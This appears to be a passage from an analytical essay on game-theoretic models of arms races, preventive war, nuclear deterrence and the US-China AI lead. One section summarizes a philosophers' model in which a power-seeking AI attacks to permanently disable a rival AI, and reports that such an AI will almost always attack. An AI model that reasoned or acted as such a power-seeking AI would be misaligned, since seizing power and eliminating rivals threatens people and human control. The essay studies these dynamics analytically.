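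An attacker would also have to test individual parts an extremely large number of times. To be 95 percent confident that it would miss fewer than one launcher in 4,500, it would need about 13,600 realistic trials in a row without a failure. Even then, it would have learned little about decoys or hiding places that the enemy had never shown.

Suppose the attacker relies instead on an AI simulation that puts the strike's chance of complete success at 99 percent, above the 95.7 percent the attacker needs. Suppose also that if the simulation has missed something important, the real chance is only 50 percent. Even a 10 percent chance of such a mistake lowers the overall chance of success to 94 percent, which is too low to make the attack worthwhile. The attacker would have to be at least 93 percent sure that the simulation had missed nothing important about weapons the enemy had spent decades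 trying to hide.

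## Fearon's model of an arms race with no fixed end

The attack inequality takes the technological gap as given and describes a single decision. In an indefinite race, the gap depends on what both states have already built, and a state that doesn't attack today can still attack later. Fearon's *Arming and Arms Races* (2011) models both features. It explains how large a gap has to be before attacking is worthwhile, and why equally strong rivals usually don't let such a gap develop.

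### The rules of the model

Two states interact over an endless series of periods. Each state receives resources worth v at the start of every period. Both then decide, at the same time, whether to build one unit of arms at a cost of c. After seeing each other's choice, they decide whether to attack. Arms never wear out and cost nothing to maintain.

An attacker wins for certain if it has at least m times as many arms as the defender, where m is greater than 1. The winner takes over the loser and receives v(1 + β) in every later period, while the loser receives nothing. β is between 0 and 1 and is the net gain from conquest as a share of the winner's own resources. It is higher if the winner can use more of what it captures and lower if fighting is costly. A state that attacks with less than m times its rival's arms is defeated and loses everything it has.

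In this model, the ratio of the two states' arms serves as the technological gap, r. Once r reaches m, attacking brings v(1 + β) in every later period, while peace brings at most v. Waiting longer would only delay the prize and give the rival time to build. If r is below m, attacking leads to certain ruin. The state with more arms therefore attacks exactly when r reaches m.

### Why equal rivals stop building

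Suppose both states have a units. The danger is that one of them builds while the other doesn't, which gives it a + 1 units against a. It can then win if a + 1 is at least ma. Both states are safe when a + 1 < ma, or

a > 1/(m − 1).

Fearon looks for an *equilibrium* in which decisions depend only on how many arms each state has now. An equilibrium is a pair of plans that neither state would gain by changing alone. Starting with no arms, both states build in every period until each reaches the *stable arms level*, which is the smallest whole number above 1/(m − 1), and then they stop.

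If m = 2, one unit each is not enough, because a state that built alone would have two units against one and could attack. With two units each, a state that built alone would have only three against two, so both states stop there. If m = 3, one unit each is enough. As m approaches 1, a smaller lead is enough to win, and the stable level rises without limit. At m = 1, both states build in every period and never fight.

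The table shows the resulting losses for v = 1, c = 0.5 and a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, which means each period is worth nine-tenths of the one before. The last column is a per-period average that gives later periods less weight. It would be 1 if neither state had to arm.

| Advantage needed to win, m | Stable arms level | Average payoff to each state |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 unit | 0.95 |
| 2 | 2 units | 0.91 |
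| 1.5 | 3 units | 0.86 |
| 1.1 | 11 units | 0.66 |
| 1 | none (permanent race) | 0.50 |

A unit is best understood as the amount a state can build before its rival notices and responds. Better monitoring makes this amount smaller. If it halved the size of a unit, the two states would be safe with half as many weapons.

The result holds only under two conditions. First, conquest must be worth more than the cost of one round of building, or neither state would arm. With the values above, this only requires β above about 0.06. Second, the race must be cheap enough that each state would rather run it than stay unarmed and lose everything. Otherwise, one state may build while the other stays unarmed and loses its territory.

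Because states rarely start from nothing, Fearon suggests applying the model to rivals already at a stable level when something changes. Suppose each state has two units and m falls from 2 to 1.5 because a new weapon favours attackers. If only one state built a third unit, it would have three against two, which is now just enough to win. Both states therefore have to build a third unit, even though neither has become more aggressive.

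### Why states have to guess when one is slightly ahead

If one state gets ahead, the model makes no simple prediction. Suppose m is 1.5, state 1 has five units and state 2 has four, which Fearon writes as (5,4). State 1 needs six units to attack successfully.

- If state 1 is sure to build, state 2 will build too, because six against five is not enough for an attack.
- If state 2 is sure to build, state 1 gains nothing by building and will save its money.
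- If state 1 is sure not to build, state 2 has no need to build either.
- If state 2 is sure not to build, state 1 will build and attack.

If one state's plan were predictable, the other would have a reason to act in a way that made the plan a mistake. In equilibrium, each state therefore randomizes, building with the probability that leaves its rival indifferent between building and not building. With β = 0.8 and the other values as before, Fearon's formulas imply that state 2 builds 93 percent of the time and state 1 builds 0.6 percent of the time. War follows only if state 1 builds and state 2 doesn't, which has about a 0.04 percent chance of happening in any one period.

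A slightly larger gap makes an attack almost certain. At (5,3), state 1 already has enough arms to win, and state 2 can survive only if it builds and state 1 doesn't. State 1 builds 94 percent of the time and state 2 builds 7 percent, so the chance of an attack is 99.6 percent. Fearon concludes that small imbalances at high arms levels tend to correct themselves, while larger ones tend to end in war or in surrender to threats.

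A one-unit lead is also much more dangerous early in the race. At (2,1) the leading state has twice its rival's arms and war is very likely, whereas at (5,4) its advantage is only 25 percent.

A state would waste money by buying an extra unit to reach a position like (5,4). It would have some chance of conquest there, but its expected payoff would be no better than the payoff from peace, because the rival would almost certainly catch up.

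Fearon follows the economist John Harsanyi in treating the probabilities as each side's uncertainty about the other, rather than as leaders choosing at random. A government's choice depends on details of its leaders' preferences that its rival can't see, so the rival can only guess. Fearon argues that a race between unequal states may reach a point where neither side can know whether the other will keep building.

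### When victory is uncertain

Fearon's second version replaces the threshold m with a chance of victory. It uses the ratio formula, in which a higher exponent k makes an advantage more decisive. A state with a chance p of winning prefers war to lasting peace when p(1 + β) is greater than 1, or

p > 1/(1 + β).

The gap r must therefore be greater than (1/β)^(1/k). With β = 0.8, the leading state needs a chance of victory above 56 percent, which requires a gap above 1.25 if k = 1 and above 1.12 if k = 2. These gaps are small because conquest would add 80 percent to the winner's resources and the model does not yet include nuclear retaliation.

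Fearon shows that a state would not gain by waiting to attack later with better odds, because a rival that expected an attack would build arms too, and equal additions to both sides bring the ratio of their arms closer to 1.

Equal rivals again build until neither could profit by building once more and attacking. With the same values, they stop at three units each if k = 1 and at six if k = 2. But because victory is uncertain, equal states can also fight, each with an even chance of winning. If k = 1, racing to three units gives each state an average payoff of 0.865, compared with 0.860 for fighting after the first round of building, so they race. If k = 2, racing to six units gives only 0.77, so they fight at once.

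The war starts even though neither state is ahead, because a secure peace would be too expensive. This is a commitment problem, because both states would be better off if they could commit never to build and attack. Two states that already had four or five units each would finish the race to six, because they would already have paid most of the cost.

War at the outset is more likely when weapons favour the attacker or conquest is more valuable, since both raise the stable arms level. Cheaper weapons have no clear effect on this risk. Each round of building costs less, but the states need more rounds because it is also more tempting to build once more and attack.

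### When one state builds faster

A leading state in a technological race may be able to produce more or better weapons in the same time. Suppose state 1 gets s units from each round of building and state 2 gets one. If both build every time, the gap stays at s. State 1 gains nothing by racing against a rival that keeps up, so if the gap is already large enough for attack to pay, it attacks in the first period. This happens when

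s^k > 1/β.

With β = 0.8 and k = 2, being 12 percent more productive is enough. If conquest were worth only a twentieth of the winner's resources (β = 0.05), state 1 would have to be 4.5 times as productive.

A smaller advantage leads to a race. Both states build for certain until the slower one would no longer gain from attacking, and after that they have to guess, as at (5,4). The race can end in war or in a stable peace in which the faster state has more weapons. Fearon calls this part of his analysis preliminary.

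### When only one state wants conquest

Fearon also pairs a "greedy" state, which values conquest, with a "status quo" state, which doesn't and arms only to deter an attack. If the status quo state were certain to arm, the greedy state would have no use for a large army, but then the status quo state would have no need to arm. From the first period, each state therefore has to guess what the other will do.

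Fearon calculates the outcomes for five sets of values. In 97 to 99 percent of races, the status quo state builds, the greedy state doesn't, and the race ends peacefully at once. The status quo state, which has no interest in conquest, therefore usually ends up with more arms. War occurs in 0.2 to 1.5 percent of races, but if both states build in the first round, the chance of war rises to between 2 and 46 percent.

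A weaker appetite for conquest can make war more likely. When Fearon lowers β from 0.8 to 0.7 and holds everything else fixed, the overall chance of war rises from 0.6 to 1.5 percent. The status quo state has less to fear, so it takes more risk by building less. When both states have one unit, the chance that the status quo state builds again falls from 38 to 6 percent. If β fell far enough, though, the greedy state would stop wanting war.

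### Adding nuclear retaliation

Fearon's model does not include nuclear weapons, but a simple extension that is not his can add them. Let x be the victor's expected nuclear loss per period as a share of v, calculated as the chance of retaliation multiplied by the damage it would do. The loser still receives zero, the victor now receives v(1 + β − x), and peace still brings v.

In the version with a threshold, the leading state gains by attacking at any gap of m or more if the nuclear risk, x, is less than β, and at no gap if x is greater than β. A hundredfold lead is no better than a lead of m, because a lead of m already guarantees victory and a larger lead does not reduce x.

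The switch is another form of the ceiling on q, the probability of escalation. If retaliation would leave the victor with nothing, the victor would lose its own resources and everything it had captured, a total of 1 + β. Attacking could then be worthwhile only if q were below β/(1 + β). This ceiling is 44 percent if β = 0.8 and 4.8 percent if β = 0.05. The 44 percent ceiling is very high because the model counts only resources. A government that also cared about its citizens' deaths would have a much lower ceiling.

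Once x is greater than β, neither state has a reason to build conventional arms either, so the stable level falls to zero. If only one state has nuclear weapons, its rival no longer has anything to gain from conquest but still has to fear it. The rival is then like the status quo state in Fearon's model, and so may need more conventional arms.

In the version with uncertain victory, x has a gradual effect because it reduces the gain from conquest from β to β − x. The leading state therefore needs better odds before it attacks, and equal rivals are safe with fewer arms. The table compares the two versions for β = 0.8, c = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, with m = 1.5 in the threshold version and k = 2 in the uncertain-victory version.

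| Expected nuclear loss, x | Gap needed to attack (threshold) | Stable arms level (threshold) | Gap needed to attack (uncertain victory) | Stable arms level (uncertain victory) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.1 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.2 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.2 | 1 |
| More than 0.8 | none | 0 | none | 0 |

In both versions, no lead is large enough for the leading state to attack once x exceeds β. Below that point, if a small lead already guarantees victory, the leading state would attack whether the chance of escalation is moderate or low. If victory is uncertain, every reduction in nuclear risk reduces the lead at which it attacks.

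A small nuclear risk can also prevent the war that equal rivals would otherwise fight at the start. With k = 2 and no nuclear risk, fighting was worth 0.86 to each state and racing 0.77. If x is 0.1, the stable level falls from six units to four. Racing is then worth 0.83 and fighting 0.82, so the states keep the peace.

The switch assumes that x is the same at every gap. If x rose with the gap, as in the earlier fear-of-defeat example, attacking could be worthwhile at moderate gaps but not at extreme ones. If x fell as the gap grew, attacking might not be worthwhile for the leading state until the gap was well above m.

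### How the model differs from earlier ones

The mathematician Lewis Richardson wrote the first formal models of arms races around the end of the First World War. In his equations, each state builds faster when its rival has more arms and slower when its people resist the expense. The equations can describe a race that speeds up or settles down, but the states in them don't make choices and can't attack each other.

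Later writers treated arms races as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each state prefers to arm whatever its rival does, but both would be better off if neither armed. The states can still cooperate if each threatens to resume arming when the other cheats. Fearon points out that the cheated state must survive to carry out this threat, and it may not survive if its rival can use the extra weapons to conquer it.

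For this reason, an arms control agreement can't keep equal rivals below the stable level in his model. It could help them come down from a higher one. Suppose two states have four units each and a change in their aims makes three units safe. Neither can disarm alone, because four against three would be enough of an advantage to attack, but they could both disarm together. (They would have a reason to do this only if weapons cost something to maintain.)

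The model in Powell's (1993) *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* does let states attack. In each period, two states divide their resources between military power and the things they value for their own sake, and Powell finds conditions under which neither attacks. But their arms do not accumulate from one period to the next. Fearon compares this to deciding how many soldiers to employ each year, whereas his own model is closer to building a fleet.

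Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars*, also leave out accumulation, but in their model both states choose their forces at the same time. This makes peace much harder to sustain. If two states have matching forces and neither wants war, one of them can save money by having slightly fewer soldiers without provoking an attack. If both keep cutting, one of them eventually gains by rearming and striking. A balance can't break down this way in Fearon's model, because states can't recover the money they have spent on weapons.

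Jackson and Morelli find three outcomes, depending on the cost of war. In one of their examples, a victor gains half of the loser's resources, and each period is worth half as much as the one before. If war costs each state more than half of one period's resources, neither arms and peace lasts. If it costs less than an eighth, the states fight immediately to avoid paying for armies in the future. If the cost is in between, war breaks out at an unpredictable time. Some states then arm heavily enough to attack weak ones, some stay weak, and some arm just enough to deter the strongest.

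This is less reassuring about nuclear risk than the switch. A very large expected nuclear loss would still bring peace. But within the middle range, Jackson and Morelli find that making war more damaging has no clear effect on how often it occurs, because states attack less but more of them leave themselves weak enough to be worth attacking.

### What Fearon's 2018 article changes

In the 2011 model, a state pays for each weapon once. Fearon briefly considers what would happen if weapons also cost money to maintain. With k = 1, β = 0.8 and no nuclear risk, his formula implies that upkeep of 1 percent of a state's resources per unit would raise the stable level from three units to four. The extra expense would make fighting at the outset better than racing. With upkeep of 2 percent, no arms level would be stable, because a victor with no remaining rival could stop paying for an army.

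Fearon's 2018 article, *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, centers on this problem. He also assumes that more arms give a state more influence over disputed issues in peacetime. The states can agree to limit this competition, but a "war constraint" restricts how far they can go, because each must still have enough arms to deter the other.

Suppose peace is worth 1.1 to each state before military spending, and an attack would be worth 0.84. Peace can last only if deterrence costs each state less than 0.26. As a state's spending approaches that limit, living with its rival becomes less attractive relative to trying to eliminate it. The rival then needs more arms to deter an attack, which makes peace less attractive to the rival too. Fearon argues that this feedback can make peace costly even when both states know each other's aims.

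An expected nuclear loss lowers the value of an attack, so peace can survive higher military spending. If the value fell from 0.84 to 0.64, peace could survive spending of up to 0.46. Nuclear weapons would also make peace safer, and their effect would be gradual, as it is when victory is uncertain.

In the 2018 article, the leading state can also use its superior forces to win better terms on trade, borders or alliances without attacking. These better terms shrink G, just as concessions do in the bargaining model.

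In a correction to the article, Fearon keeps a weaker form of the finding that a peaceful state may arm more heavily than a greedy one. He writes that when one state comes to value territory more, the other's arms level "tends to increase". He notes a parallel with the political scientist David Lake's argument that democracies may be "powerful pacifists", well armed but with little interest in conquest.

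*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) extends the 2018 model to cases in which war happens. As weapons begin to favour the attacker, states at first become worse off because they must spend more on deterrence. If the attacker's advantage grows much further, war becomes certain, but it is also shorter and cheaper, and the winner no longer needs an army. States can therefore be better off on average than in a heavily armed peace. Bressler and colleagues warn that leaders have often expected quick victories and got years of slaughter, as when Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. Nuclear retaliation would be a further objection, since even a short conventional war could end with the loss of several cities.

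### Information, bargaining and technology

In Fearon's main model, each state knows what the other wants and exactly how many arms it has. He also analyses a case in which neither state knows whether the other is greedy. Suppose both have one unit, two units each would be safe, k = 1, and c and δ are as before. A state that only wants security builds if it thinks there is more than an 8 percent chance that its rival is greedy. If it puts the chance at 5 percent, it doesn't build, and a greedy rival then builds and attacks. Better monitoring makes peaceful states quicker to arm, because it lets them respond in smaller and cheaper steps.

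Other models suggest that uncertainty does more damage than this. Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, shows that a build-up can give a rival good reason to be more afraid, even if nobody is biased. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2010), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, find that weapons always help to deter war when information is complete, but can make peace either easier or harder to sustain when states are unsure what their rivals will do. Under that uncertainty, an unequal balance can sometimes make peace easier to sustain. Fearon's advice to build up to a safe level is therefore less reliable when governments are unsure of each other's plans.

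The model also leaves out bargaining. If one state gets far enough ahead to attack, its rival could offer it territory or money, and Fearon accepts that this might prevent the fighting. The gap m would then be the point at which the leading state can make serious demands. Bargaining would not prevent the war that equal states fight at the outset, because any division of resources they agreed on would still require costly arms to keep it secure.

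Even when bargaining works, it affects how heavily states arm. Jackson and Morelli find that if binding settlements become more likely, war becomes less common overall, but more states arm heavily to extract concessions. When a settlement turns out to be impossible, war is more likely than it would have been before.

The most important limitation of Fearon's model for a technological race is that its weapons are all alike and each state adds them one at a time. A high arms level protects a state in the model because one more unit barely changes the ratio. If each side has thirty units and only one state builds another, its advantage is about 3 percent. But a new technology may improve everything a state already has. If the leading state's forces became twice as effective, the ratio would be 2 whether each side had three units or thirty. With m = 1.5, the leading state could attack at once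 in either case.

The version with unequal building rates comes closer to this situation, because s can represent better weapons as well as more of them. But s is constant, so the model can't describe a lead that grows or fades over time, or a leading state that must decide whether to use its advantage before the rival catches up.

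## When a leading state in an open-ended race would attack and when it would wait

In Fearon's version with unequal building rates, the faster state's advantage stays constant, but a real technological lead usually grows or shrinks. A leading state will have better odds of winning a war next year if its lead is growing, but may never have odds this good again if its rival is catching up.

### A lead that is growing

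Suppose the technological gap is r₀ today and grows by a fraction g each year. If attack becomes worthwhile at a gap of r*, the leading state reaches that point after

t = ln(r*/r₀) / ln(1 + g) years.

Here g is the growth of the ratio, not of the leading state's own capability. If the leading state's capability grows by 50 percent a year and its rival's by 25 percent, the ratio grows by only 20 percent a year.

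If the gap starts at r₀ = 1.5 and grows by g = 20 percent a year, the leading state in the worked example with k = 2 waits about 2.5 years to attack when the escalation probability, q, is 3 percent, because it needs a gap of 2.4. At q = 4 percent it needs a gap of 4.4, which takes 5.9 years, so one more percentage point of nuclear risk delays the attack by more than three years. At 4.5 percent or more, no gap is large enough for it to attack, however fast the lead grows.

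The formula gives the earliest date at which attacking is worth as much as peace, which is when the gap reaches r*. A leading state that is still pulling ahead can do better by attacking later, as the table shows for q = 3 percent. The last column reduces the value of an attack by a tenth for each year of delay.

| Years from now | Gap r | Chance of victory | Value of attacking then | Value as seen from today |
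|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.4 | 85% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 91% | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 93% | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 5.4 | 97% | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 9.3 | 99% | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 15 | 23 | 99.8% | 0.30 | 0.06 |

The best time for the leading state to attack is in about seven years, when it has more than five times its rival's capability. Until then, waiting another year gains more by raising the chance of victory than it loses through delay. Waiting is also better without any nuclear risk, since attacking today would then be worth 0.28, while planning to attack in three or four years would be worth about 0.47.

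A state that waits may also not need to attack, because its rival gives up more as the gap widens and G shrinks. But waiting is risky if the lead might stop growing, or if the rival uses the time to hide its missiles better. The leading state can also wait too long. In the earlier example where fear of defeat drives q, attacking stopped being worthwhile at a gap of about 9, which this state would pass in roughly ten years. The lagging state can see the same trend, which gives it its own reasons to strike early.

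### A lead that is shrinking

A leading state that expects its rival to catch up has the same preventive motive as the weaker state in Fearon's example. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (Liu and Wen 2021) models a version of this problem, building on a 2006 article by Powell. Two states divide a prize every year. The rising state makes an offer, and the declining state accepts it or fights. The winner of a war keeps the whole prize for ever.

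Let p₁ be the leading state's chance of winning today and p₂ its chance from next year on. A year is worth δ times the year before. To keep the numbers simple, let permanent control of the whole prize be worth 1, and let c be the cost of war in that unit. (A one-time loss of c is then as bad as losing a fraction c of the prize every year.) The leading state attacks if

p₁ − c > (1 − δ) + δ × max(0, p₂ − c).

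The left side is the value of war today. The right side is the most the leading state can get by waiting. This year, its rival can offer it the entire prize, which is worth 1 − δ. From next year, the rival needs to offer only what the leading state would gain from war at the new odds, or nothing if that value is negative. Liu and Wen omit this floor of zero from their condition, but it matters when war is very costly.

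Suppose p₁ = 0.8, p₂ = 0.4 and δ = 0.9. If c is 0.1, war is worth 0.7 and waiting is worth 0.37, so the leading state attacks. Once c is above 0.4, the leading state would no longer fight next year, so waiting is worth only this year's prize, 0.1. War now is worth more than that until c reaches 0.7, so the leading state attacks at any c below 0.7.

With k = 2, these odds correspond to a gap that falls from 2 to about 0.8 in a single year. A smaller fall would have almost the same effect, because the limit on c is 0.7 for any p₂ of 70 percent or less. The speed of the fall matters more. If the same fall took six or seven years (δ = 0.5), the rival could offer the whole prize throughout, and the leading state would attack only if c were below 0.2. If the lead were steady, the leading state wouldn't attack at all, since its rival could always offer it as much as war would bring.

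The model was written for trade wars, though Liu and Wen note that "war" can also mean a military one. They use it to show how a rising state can protect itself by making itself less worth conquering. Suppose trade barriers halve the value of the prize, and a war would prevent their removal. With the same odds and c = 0.1, war is worth 0.3 to the leading state, while waiting is worth up to 0.32 because peace lets the barriers come down later. They suggest that barriers between the United States and China had this effect before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. The leading state can also avoid war by using low-level conflict to slow its rival's rise, which Schram studied in 2021.

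### How nuclear risk closes the window

The cost c includes the expected nuclear loss, so c = I + qD. With I = 0.1 and the limit of 0.7, the leading state attacks only if q is below 3 percent when D is 20, or below 0.6 percent when D is 100. Better odds of winning today raise the acceptable q only slightly. With D at 20, a state certain to win now could accept a q of up to 4 percent.

That calculation counts only the lagging state's weapons. The leading state usually has nuclear weapons too, and these would protect it after its rival had overtaken it. The condition above assumes that a declining state gets nothing once it can no longer bear the losses of a war. If its arsenal guaranteed it half the prize regardless of the conventional balance, waiting would be worth 0.55, and attacking would be better only if c were below 0.25, which with D = 20 means q below 0.75 percent. Fearon's argument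 that a surviving arsenal protects a state's vital interests therefore weakens the case for preventive war even when the attacker is far ahead.

A government will also rarely be sure that its rival is about to catch up. Suppose the leading state's chance of victory falls from 0.8 to 0.4 next year with probability b, and otherwise stays at 0.8. Without nuclear risk, and with I = 0.1, attacking is the better choice if b is above about 8 percent. That threshold is so low that a few worrying intelligence reports could convince a government it had been reached. At q = 2 percent and D = 20, b has to be above 26 percent, and at q = 2.5 percent, above 44 percent. As q approaches 3 percent, the leading state has to be certain that it is losing its lead.

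### How diffusion limits a lead

Whether a lead grows or shrinks depends partly on *diffusion*, the spread of the leading state's discoveries to its rival. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), the lagging state advances through its own research, at a speed a, and through diffusion, which closes a fixed fraction d of the remaining gap each month. (Gan measures the gap as a difference on a scale of AI capability, not as a ratio.) If the leading state advances at a speed v, the gap moves toward

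(v − a) / d.

Suppose the leading state advances 3 points a month, its rival's own research adds 1 point, and diffusion closes 10 percent of the gap each month. The gap settles at 20 points, where diffusion gives the rival the 2 extra points a month it needs to keep pace. If the leading state sped up to 5 points a month, the gap would settle at 40.

The timing formula assumes no diffusion. Suppose the gap r would grow by 20 percent a year without diffusion, but diffusion removes 15 percent of log r each year. Starting from 1.5, the gap levels off at about 3.4. The leading state then needs 5.6 years to reach 2.4, rather than 2.5 years, and it never reaches 4.4. The leading state may therefore never reach a threshold, even when nuclear risk is below the ceiling.

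Diffusion also affects how quickly a leading state could lose its position. Gan distinguishes the *calendar lag*, the time since the leading state was where its rival is now, from the *catch-up time*, how long the leading state could stop before its rival drew level. Catch-up takes longer because there is less left to copy as the gap closes. Let u be the amount of progress the rival gets from diffusion for each unit it gets from its own research. If the rival was keeping pace beforehand and its own research speed stays constant, the catch-up time divided by the calendar lag is

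(1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u.

If diffusion and research contribute equally to the rival's progress, a six-month lead lasts a little over eight months after the leading state stops. If diffusion supplies four-fifths of that progress, the lead lasts about twelve months. Gan uses six and twelve months as his main case, figures he takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than estimating them from data.

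The leading state gets this extra time because its rival relies on copying and does little research of its own, but that research speeds up as the rival acquires more computing power. If both states pause, Gan's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two, even though the gap has not changed. A rival with as much computing power as the leading state would need only 4.4 months from the start.

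Gan's paper examines another way for a leading state to respond to this danger, a verified agreement in which both sides stop. The risk of timely detection must be high enough that neither government gains by cheating, and inspections must not cost more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's main example, about a 32 percent chance of catching a secret advance in time is enough. As the catch-up time gets shorter, inspectors have to look harder. The two sides in his example can sustain a pause for 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, they could sustain it for 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, they couldn't start one. These durations depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration.

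### Attack time, defence time and lag

One model of rival AI systems puts the lead directly into the decision to attack. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine two advanced, power-seeking AIs, one of which arrives some time after the other. The earlier one needs an attack time, AT, to plan and carry out an attack that would permanently disable its rival. The later one starts after a lag, LT, and needs a defence time, DT, to protect itself. The attack succeeds if

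AT < LT + DT.

If an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 3 and the lag is 15, the defender is ready on day 18 and the attack fails. If the lag is 60 days and the attack takes 6, the attack succeeds on day 6, long before the defender can start preparing on day 60. How quickly the AIs developed before they could start preparing doesn't matter, as long as both took equally long.

The same inequality can be applied to states. Pimpale thinks a state with a large enough AI lead would need two to five years to build the forces for a disarming strike. With a seven-month lead, its attack would succeed only if its rival's defence took more than 17 months to build in the two-year case, or more than 53 months in the five-year case. But the rival doesn't have to match the leader's AI before it starts to defend itself. It can hide missiles under nets and build decoys immediately, and then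 its lag in AI gives the attacker no advantage.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also consider an attacker that is unsure of the three times. It attacks if attacking has a higher expected value than holding back. In one example, the attacker believes it has at least a 92 percent chance of success. They conclude that an AI in this position will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty. The penalties they discuss are lost trade and retaliation in general.

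Nuclear retaliation is a very large penalty for a failed attack. Suppose success is worth 1, holding back 0 and failure −20. The attacker then needs more than a 95.2 percent chance of success, so it would wait if its chance were 92 percent. If failure were worth −5, it would need more than 83.3 percent and would attack. This is the same calculation as for a disarming strike, without the cost of the operation. It assumes that a successful attack leaves the defender unable to retaliate. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), a separate paper by Goldstein and Peter Salib, asks whether AGI will break nuclear deterrence.

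More rivals make attack less attractive, because the attacker has to defeat each of them before that rival is ready. If an attacker had a 96 percent chance of disarming each of two nuclear-armed rivals, and the outcomes were independent, it would have a 92 percent chance of disarming both.

### Races in which nobody can attack

Most other models of technological races leave out war and cover how the gap between states affects spending, safety or cooperation. *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements* (Koubi 1998) examines how much states spend on developing a new weapon. In its model, states tend to spend the most at technological parity, and the leader outspends the laggard, but both spend more when the laggard catches up. A leading state in danger of losing its position can therefore respond by spending more, an option the preventive-war condition leaves out.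 The balance can also change suddenly. *Military Technology Races* (Koubi 1999) gives the example of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme of the 1980s, which might have put the United States in a dominant position if it had worked.

In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager ask when two rivals can agree not to race. The laggard gives up one dangerous kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that when being ahead is very valuable, this deal works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is nearly level has a good chance of winning, so it has less reason to stop. One that is very far behind can't threaten to catch up, so the leader has less reason to share anything. Sharing knowledge can succeed where payments would fail, because it keeps the laggard able to resume the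 race if the leader breaks its promise.

The laggard's ability to catch up makes a sharing agreement possible, but it also gives the leading state a reason to start a preventive war. This problem does not arise in Stafford and Trager's model because the states in it can't attack each other.

Small gaps can also make a disastrous accident more likely. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead decides the outcome, because states have more to gain from neglecting safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed* adds that a laggard close behind a bitter rival may gamble on getting ahead by deploying a technology before it is safe. The disaster in these models is an accident that harms everyone, not retaliation against an attacker.

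| Model | Effect of the gap | Can a state or AI attack? | Does it include nuclear retaliation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fearon (2011) | The leading state attacks once the gap is large enough | Yes | No |
| Liu and Wen, after Powell | A leading state may attack if it expects to lose its lead | Yes | No, but c can include it |
| Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein | A longer lag helps the attacker | Yes | Only as a general penalty for failure |
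| Koubi (1998) | Both sides spend more as the gap closes | No | No |
| *The IAEA Solution* | A bargain may need a gap of medium size | No | No |
| Gan | A longer catch-up time makes a pause easier to monitor | No | No |

None of these models combines a changing gap, a choice of when to attack and an explicit risk of nuclear retaliation. The calculations above combine all three in a simple way but, unlike Fearon's model, they do not let the two states respond to each other's plans.

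### The present gap between the United States and China

Estimates of the American lead in AI differ in size and even in direction. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of model capability. Since 2023, every model at the top of this index has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. In the spring of 2026, CAISI (2026), a US government centre that evaluates AI, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November that the lag could reach nine months, citing American export controls and a crackdown on *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

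Comparisons of test scores suggest that the AI gap between the US and China is closing. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence analysts found a gap of 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. Caixin Global (2026) reported 2.7 percent from Stanford University's AI Index in April, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 percent in October. China Daily is a state newspaper, but its figure is close to Stanford's.

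These findings can all be true. If one model scores 97 out of 100 and another scores 94, their scores differ by about 3 percent, but the weaker model makes twice as many mistakes. Scores also bunch together when a test becomes too easy for the best models, even if the weaker one took eight months to reach that level. Measuring the gap in months avoids that problem but depends on release dates, so the gap can change suddenly when one company releases a new model. All of these comparisons leave out models that companies or governments keep private.

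The gap also varies by subject. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, on hacking tasks. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it performed significantly below the newest leading models. For a military comparison, the gap in hacking ability may matter more than a 3 percent difference on general tests.

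Some evidence on diffusion comes from *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. A lagging state with enough computers can use these models even if its own laboratories produce nothing, so it need not fall much more than four months behind. But DeepSeek and other Chinese companies make some of the leading open models, so the four-month figure is partly another measure of the Chinese lag. It also doesn't show how much Chinese laboratories rely on American discoveries.

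An American government could conclude from this evidence that its lead is safe or that the lead is about to disappear. In the example with b, the first belief favours waiting, while the second could favour attack if the nuclear risk were low enough.

### Why months of lead do not convert directly into r

A lead in months says how long ago the leading state was where its rival is now. To turn it into a ratio, one also has to know how much military capability has improved in the meantime. If capability multiplies by A each year, a lead of n months gives

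r = A^(n/12).

If AI doubled military effectiveness every year, a seven-month lead would give r = 1.5. If it raised effectiveness by 10 percent a year, the same lead would give only r = 1.06. The worked example requires r = 2.4 at q = 3 percent, and for a seven-month lead to give that, effectiveness would have to multiply by about 4.4 every year. At q = 4 percent the example requires r = 4.4, and effectiveness would have to multiply by more than 12 every year. Under the formula, a constant lead in months gives a constant r unless progress speeds up. If the annual factor rose from 2 to 4, the same seven-month lead would give r = 2.2 instead of 1.5.

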